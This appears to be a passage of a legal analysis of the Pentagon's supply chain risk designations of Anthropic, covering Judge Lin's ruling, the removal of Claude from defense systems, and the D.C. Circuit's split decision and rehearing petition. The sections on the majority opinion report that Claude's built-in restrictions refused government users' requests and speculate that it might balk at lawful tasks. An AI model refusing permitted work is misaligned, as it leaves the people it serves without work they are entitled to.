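Anthropic predicted that the measures, if they took full effect, would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 and 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-linked clients. The losses it could already document were smaller. The partner that dropped Claude for its Food and Drug Administration work had an Anthropic contract worth several million dollars a year. Many defense contractors were looking to end their use of Claude, and investors had raised concerns.

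Trade associations said some of their members had built Claude into products they sold to the government and might have to redesign them. In their brief, the associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and companies with no clear guidance on what they had to remove.

The government again pointed to Anthropic's growth, and added that the company still had its federal contracts and "continues to speak freely". Lin attributed all of this to her preliminary injunction.

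The government's point does weaken the largest estimate somewhat. Anthropic grew while the Section 4713 designation remained in effect, which suggests that most of the predicted loss would have come from the contractor boycott and the government-wide ban, not from exclusion from military purchases. The estimate was also Anthropic's own, and it assumed the company would lose all its business with federal agencies and defense contractors. But the two directives ordered an end to that business, and the government offered no evidence to rebut the figures.

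### The deadline for removing Claude

The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully, as had the March injunction from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department had started moving to other suppliers well before August.

The Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic changed more than once. Hegseth's original six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, the day of the ruling. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the department 180 days, until 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed that she had issued a second memorandum on 2 April, restarting the 180 days and moving the deadline to 29 September.

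The two memorandums were almost identical, except that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The date suggests that this was because Lin's March injunction, which took effect on 2 April, prohibited any instruction that furthered the Section 3252 designation. Davies may have been trying to present the removal as an ordinary change of supplier. In practice, military offices and contractors still had to do much the same thing.

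The Air Force Research Laboratory went further on 9 July, when it told its contractors to look for Anthropic products anywhere in their systems, report them by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Breaking Defense noted that this could be difficult because software companies build on each other's products, and a user may not know that an application relies on Claude. Contractors therefore still had to find and remove Claude despite the injunction against the boycott.

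Lin's August ruling did not change the September deadline either. The Pentagon still had the Section 4713 designation, which the D.C. Circuit upheld four days before the deadline, as Reuters reported.

### How far the transition got

Most of the progress figures come from Emil Michael. In June, he said the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of the transition, according to MeriTalk. Shortly before the ruling, he told Breitbart that it had deleted more than 90 percent of Anthropic's software (cited in Harici, *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*). On 10 September, he put the figure at about 90 percent and expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The last two figures may not be comparable, since the September one concerned classified systems and the earlier one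 all of the department's systems.

Michael also said that Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence, had switched months earlier, and that its users could now choose between models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. He said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. That is an ordinary procurement reason of the kind Lin's ruling allows, and the Pentagon could have acted on it without a supply chain risk designation.

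The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to the Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Pentagon therefore seems to have finished close to its deadline, though it is unclear whether every system met it. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar is well placed to know about Maven, but his company has a commercial interest in saying that the change went smoothly.

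### Reactions to the ruling

Anthropic welcomed the decision and said it wanted to work productively with the government on national security. The Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Two weeks later, Michael told an audience that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk under the other law and that the Washington case was "the more important one". He also accused the company of shopping for a favorable court in San Francisco.

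Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said the ruling "removes uncertainty" for companies that want to work with the government. This was optimistic for defense contractors, who still faced the September deadline and a second designation. The ruling made less immediate difference to civilian agencies, because the March injunction had already suspended the president's ban. It is unclear how many have gone back to Claude since August, and the ruling does not require them to.

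## Why did another court uphold a parallel designation a month later?

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The Pentagon had less to prove in that case because Section 4713 covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, not just an adversary who may subvert a national security system. But the courts also disagreed on points that the difference in statutory wording cannot explain, including why Hegseth acted. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the designation remains in force.

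### The refusal to suspend the designation

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the designation while the case was pending. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April, less than two weeks after Lin granted similar relief in San Francisco.

The judges weighed what each side stood to lose and did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They expected Anthropic to suffer "some degree of irreparable harm", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but a suspension would have forced the government "to prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor". On Anthropic's side, they saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That description was probably fair, because Lin's injunction had taken effect six days earlier and blocked the measures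 that threatened most of Anthropic's revenue.

National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* objected that a suspension would not have forced the government to use Claude, though it thought the judges were right to be cautious. Lin's injunction supports that objection, since it blocked the first designation but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude. The Justice Department had also argued that the judges had no power to suspend the designation, because the statute that sends these cases to the D.C. Circuit does not expressly provide for it. The judges left that question open and expedited the case instead.

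### The May argument and the extra briefs

Bloomberg reported that at the argument on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the panel that Hegseth was legally required to look for less intrusive measures first. Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, pressed Dunbar on how hard it is to trust an opaque model. According to Law & Crime, Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, said that "for the life of me" she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness". She also spoke of "spectacular overreach".

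Reporters disagreed about which way the judges were leaning. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* said the panel would probably rule against the Pentagon, while Bloomberg's headline described the judges as skeptical of Anthropic. Bloomberg was right about the two judges who formed the majority.

The government's account of the danger had changed in Washington as well as in San Francisco. In a filing quoted by Law & Crime, Anthropic said Hegseth's designation had rested largely on the claim that the company kept an "operational veto" over Claude after deployment, which it called "a demonstrably false premise that he now abandons". It argued that this retreat alone made the designation unlawful. The government sent the judges a letter on 12 May updating statements in its brief and a declaration, according to the Washington docket.

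Two days after the argument, the judges asked both sides for more briefs. On 4 June, the day those were due, Anthropic reported that the Pentagon had decided the company's request for reconsideration. The court then joined the case with a second petition from Anthropic and ordered another round of briefs, which Henderson would have refused. The last of these arrived on 3 August. MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* reported Anthropic's position that the June decision did not cure the defects in the original designation.

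Anthropic also sent the judges a new precedent on 19 August, probably *Hesai*, the due process ruling that the same court had issued the day before. The government replied on 26 August, one day before Lin's ruling.

### Why the majority accepted the security risk

Katsas wrote the opinion in *Anthropic*, and Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a risk covered by Section 4713, whether the department itself or its contractors used it.

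The majority first noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks" the company wants to block, which Anthropic had never hidden. The judges added that these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. They also cited a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas military operation. In their view, the dispute left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

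Katsas described how Anthropic shapes its models. The company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles for how the model should behave. Katsas quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who had said this training makes Claude balance helpfulness against harm and respect "individual privacy and political freedom". He also quoted Amodei, who had said the training produces "a coherent, wholesome, and balanced psychology".

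Unlike the sabotage argument, these quotations help the government raise concerns about Claude's performance without accusing Anthropic of lying. A model trained to value privacy might hesitate over a lawful surveillance task even if the contract permitted it and nobody at Anthropic had planned that result.

Section 4713 suits this argument better than Section 3252 does. Its definition of supply chain risk includes the possibility that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design so as to "deny" its use. Training a model to refuse certain tasks changes its design and can deny users its use for those tasks. Read literally, the definition could cover such training even if the developer has good intentions and discloses it.

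The same reading could cover much ordinary engineering. For example, many commercial drones contain software that stops them from flying near airports. The manufacturer has deliberately denied the owner a particular use, which could matter to an army fighting near a runway. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic similarly complains that the majority's rule applies "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny.

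The government could answer that a risk under the definition does not by itself permit an exclusion, because the secretary must also make the written findings on necessity and milder measures. An army that knows about the drone's limits can usually buy another model or ask the maker to remove the limits. But those findings limit the secretary only if judges examine them closely, and the Pentagon could also have bought another AI model.

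### Why the majority rejected the due process claim

The majority held that the Pentagon had treated Anthropic fairly because it "promptly notified" the company of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and gave it a fair chance to contest the exclusion in a hearing afterward.

Section 4713 allows this order of events in urgent cases. According to Morse, the majority upheld an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds. Section 3252 has no equivalent procedure, so the government could not rely on one in Lin's court.

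A statute cannot reduce what the Constitution requires, though, and the D.C. Circuit had applied that rule in *Hesai* five weeks earlier. Katsas and Rao had to follow *Hesai* because a panel's decision binds later panels of the same court. The clearest distinction between the cases is that the Pentagon claimed a specific urgent need to exclude Anthropic, while in *Hesai* it had made only a general appeal to national security.

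In its emergency motion in March, Anthropic had pointed out a weakness in the Pentagon's claim of urgency. The Pentagon had barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for months.

### Why the majority rejected the First Amendment claim

Katsas agreed with Lin on two of the three parts of the retaliation test. He wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy about the safe use of AI, and that the exclusion was clearly serious enough to count as a penalty. But he could "discern no causal connection between the two". According to the passage published by Reason, the Pentagon acted "because Anthropic refused to agree to a contract term the Department deemed essential".

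He based this mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025. It included the company in a $200 million award and tried to expand the relationship. It kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when the talks broke down, and Hegseth announced the exclusion the day after Amodei's final refusal.

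Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, writing that such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive branch has acted lawfully. He also noted that the post was largely about the contract. In it, Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon and demanded access to its models for every lawful purpose. Katsas concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual" and that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a relationship it considered dangerous.

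Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could end its contracts with Anthropic, but the designation went further by stopping other companies from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson dissented because she concluded that Section 4713 did not authorize the exclusion. That was enough to decide the case for Anthropic, so she did not reach the First Amendment claim. In its summary of the case, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that the company "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary must be missing a "not", since a judge who thought Anthropic met the definition would have had no reason to call the exclusion unauthorized.

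Her remarks in May suggest that she disagreed with the majority because she read the statute's verbs as describing the conduct of a bad actor and found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The verb "manipulate" can support either side. A pilot manipulates the controls and a fraudster manipulates a market, but only the fraudster has done anything wrong. Section 4713 puts the word after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which favors the meaning that implies wrongdoing. However, the list also includes "extract data", which a person can do for innocent reasons.

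Henderson reads Section 4713 much as Lin read Section 3252. If Henderson is right, the broader wording of Section 4713 does not help the Pentagon much, because a designation would still require a bad motive on Anthropic's part.

### How the two rulings compare

Katsas did not mention Lin's ruling in his opening summary of the decision or in the First Amendment passage that Reason published. He did not have to follow it, because rulings by a trial court in California do not bind the D.C. Circuit.

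| Issue | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252: an adversary threatens a national security system | Section 4713: any person threatens almost any information technology |
| Record | Administrative record, plus outside evidence on the Constitution and pretext | A separate record on similar facts, including Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude |
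| Definition of risk | Covert acts or hacks; openly refusing a contract term does not count | Anthropic's built-in restrictions and doubts about Claude's performance can qualify |
| Deference | Owed, but the Pentagon gave no reason to expect sabotage | Weighing the risks of new technology is the secretary's responsibility |
| Opacity | Every AI developer's models have the same problem | The Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would do what it needed |
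| Speech | Officials punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon responded to a refused contract term |
| Process | Notice had to come first because there was no emergency | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Remedy | Designation canceled and directives blocked | Both petitions denied, so the designation stands |

### Differences that come from the statutes

The two conclusions about supply chain risk can both be right because the judges applied different tests. Lin asked whether an adversary might covertly subvert a military system. Katsas and Rao asked whether anyone might manipulate a product in a way that interfered with its use. A company that openly trains its model to refuse some tasks could be a supply chain risk under the second test but not the first.

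The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the designation along with the president's government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, and she considered their motive together. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon purchases. Trump's post about "Leftwing nut jobs" and the ban on unrelated business with military contractors are strong evidence of punishment, but they are weaker evidence of the motive for an exclusion limited to the Pentagon's own supply chain.

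The rules of proof differed somewhat. In Lin's court, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted anyway. Katsas said Anthropic had to prove every part of its claim. He found no link between the speech and the exclusion, so he did not need to consider what the Pentagon would have done without the speech.

### Disagreements about the same facts

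Hegseth signed both determinations on 3 March, and the Pentagon relied on Michael's memorandum for both. Lin concluded that Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, while Katsas concluded that he was responding to its refusal of a contract term. The two statutes are worded differently, but that does not explain why the judges disagreed about his motive.

Katsas and Lin disagreed partly about which speech mattered. In his opening summary, Katsas described it as Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Lin focused on the company's public statements about the contract dispute. The Pentagon's patience in 2024 and 2025 is good evidence that it did not mind Anthropic's general views on AI safety, but much weaker evidence of how officials would react to Anthropic criticizing the Pentagon's demands in the newspapers, because that had not happened yet.

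Both judges also relied on Amodei's statement of 26 February. Katsas treated it as Anthropic's refusal of the term, while Lin treated it as public criticism for which Anthropic was penalized the next day. It was both, so the timing alone cannot show whether Hegseth was responding to the refusal or the criticism. Katsas explains the date better, because Hegseth had set a deadline for accepting the term. But Lin's reading has stronger evidence in Michael's memorandum, which lists Anthropic's publicity among the reasons for distrust. In the passage Reason published, Katsas answered the argument about Hegseth's post but did not discuss that part of the memorandum.

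The judges also described the military operation differently. Lin could not tell from her record what an Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon vendor, and she found no further action by the company. Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract's prohibitions applied to the operation. The D.C. Circuit may have had more evidence, since it can examine classified material in these cases. If it did not, the majority drew a much firmer conclusion from the same limited evidence.

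The majority also treated Claude's refusals of government requests as support for the exclusion, but the refusals that Lin had considered, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved only the commercial model. The majority may have had those refusals in mind. They show how a built-in restriction can frustrate a government user, but they are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a military operation. Moreover, the two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract.

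The remaining disagreement is about how much judges should require of the Pentagon when a technology is new. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because balancing such risks was his responsibility. Lin also deferred to the Pentagon's expertise, but she wanted a reason to think that Anthropic in particular was dangerous. The government had conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. The majority seems to have thought that the dispute over permitted uses set Anthropic apart. Such a dispute is a fair reason to trust a supplier less, but this reasoning also means that a supplier's objections to a contract can become part of the evidence that it is a security risk.

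### How lawyers and commentators reacted

Much of the published legal criticism of the D.C. Circuit is about its reading of the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words pointed to a different set of threats. He acknowledged that legislative history, such as committee reports and floor speeches, does not settle what a law means, but noted that Supreme Court justices of different outlooks have recently been willing to look beyond the text. Lin had used a committee report in the same way to interpret Section 3252.

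Frazier's objection is strongest if the text is unclear, and "manipulate" arguably is. A judge who thinks the word's meaning is clear will see no need for the history. Congress also chose broader language in 2018 than it had used for the Pentagon's earlier law, which suggests it wanted to cover more.

*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the computer and communications trade association CCIA, argued that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court and its members have an interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable. A contractor that can check its software for malicious code still has no reliable way to predict which limits on a product a future secretary will find unacceptable.

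*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) welcomed the decision as support for Hegseth's main argument, that the military should not have to depend on an AI company whose limits might interfere with vital missions. Lin had agreed with that argument, but the two courts differed over whether the Pentagon could also label the supplier a security risk and keep it out of other companies' military work.

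The opinion lists only one outside brief for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. The imbalance shows that the case worried a wide range of people outside the AI industry, but it evidently did not persuade the majority.

Lin's decision drew praise from civil liberties commentators. The day after the ruling, Cathy Gellis called it a significant win that gave Anthropic all the relief it had sought, in a post on the technology blog Techdirt (collected in Gellis and Masnick, *supply chain risk*). She also described Hegseth's demands as "dangerously unethical", a judgment about the underlying dispute that Lin had been careful not to make.

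### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the panel or the full court ("en banc"). Full-court rehearings are rare and usually require a conflict with earlier decisions or a question of exceptional importance. Anthropic argued that its case had both. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said the majority's decision conflicted with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own precedent and Lin's ruling.

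The conflict with the D.C. Circuit's own cases is probably the most useful of these arguments, because full-court rehearings are partly meant to keep panels consistent. *Hesai* is an obvious example on due process. The conflict with Lin's ruling is less direct, since she applied a different statute and her court ranks below the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic also warned that the decision "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarized the company's argument as a warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation.

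The petition was still pending on 20 November, the date of the latest confirmed report. Morse predicted that the court would grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. These cases show that the full court sometimes corrects its panels in such disputes, but not how often it declines to. When the full court takes a case, it usually sets aside the panel's judgment first. Doing so here would not suspend the designation, which was already in force before the panel ruled.

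Anthropic can also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. It does not have to do so yet, because the 90-day deadline normally starts only after the appeals court has dealt with a timely rehearing request.

### Which measures are in force

The Section 4713 designation is in force. It excludes Anthropic from the Pentagon's covered purchases and bars defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) described. It does not apply to other agencies' purchases or to a contractor's unrelated business.

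Lin canceled the Section 3252 designation, so it is not in force. Her permanent injunction also still blocks the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's contractor boycott. Anthropic is still designated a supply chain risk in the Pentagon's own purchasing, but under only one of the two statutes.

The government's Ninth Circuit appeal of Lin's March preliminary injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court had put the appeal on hold and told the government to file a motion within 21 days after the Washington case was resolved. Counting from the panel's decision, the deadline would have been 16 October, but Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, so the Washington case was arguably not yet resolved.

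An appeal from a preliminary injunction usually becomes moot once the judge issues a final injunction, so the government would normally need to file a new appeal to overturn the August judgment. It generally had 60 days to do so, until about 26 October. The Clearinghouse's summary of 19 October mentions only the older appeal, and there is no confirmed report of a new one. If the government did appeal in time, it could cite the D.C. Circuit's conclusions on speech and due process. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow those conclusions, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713 would not settle whether Anthropic is an adversary under Section 3252.
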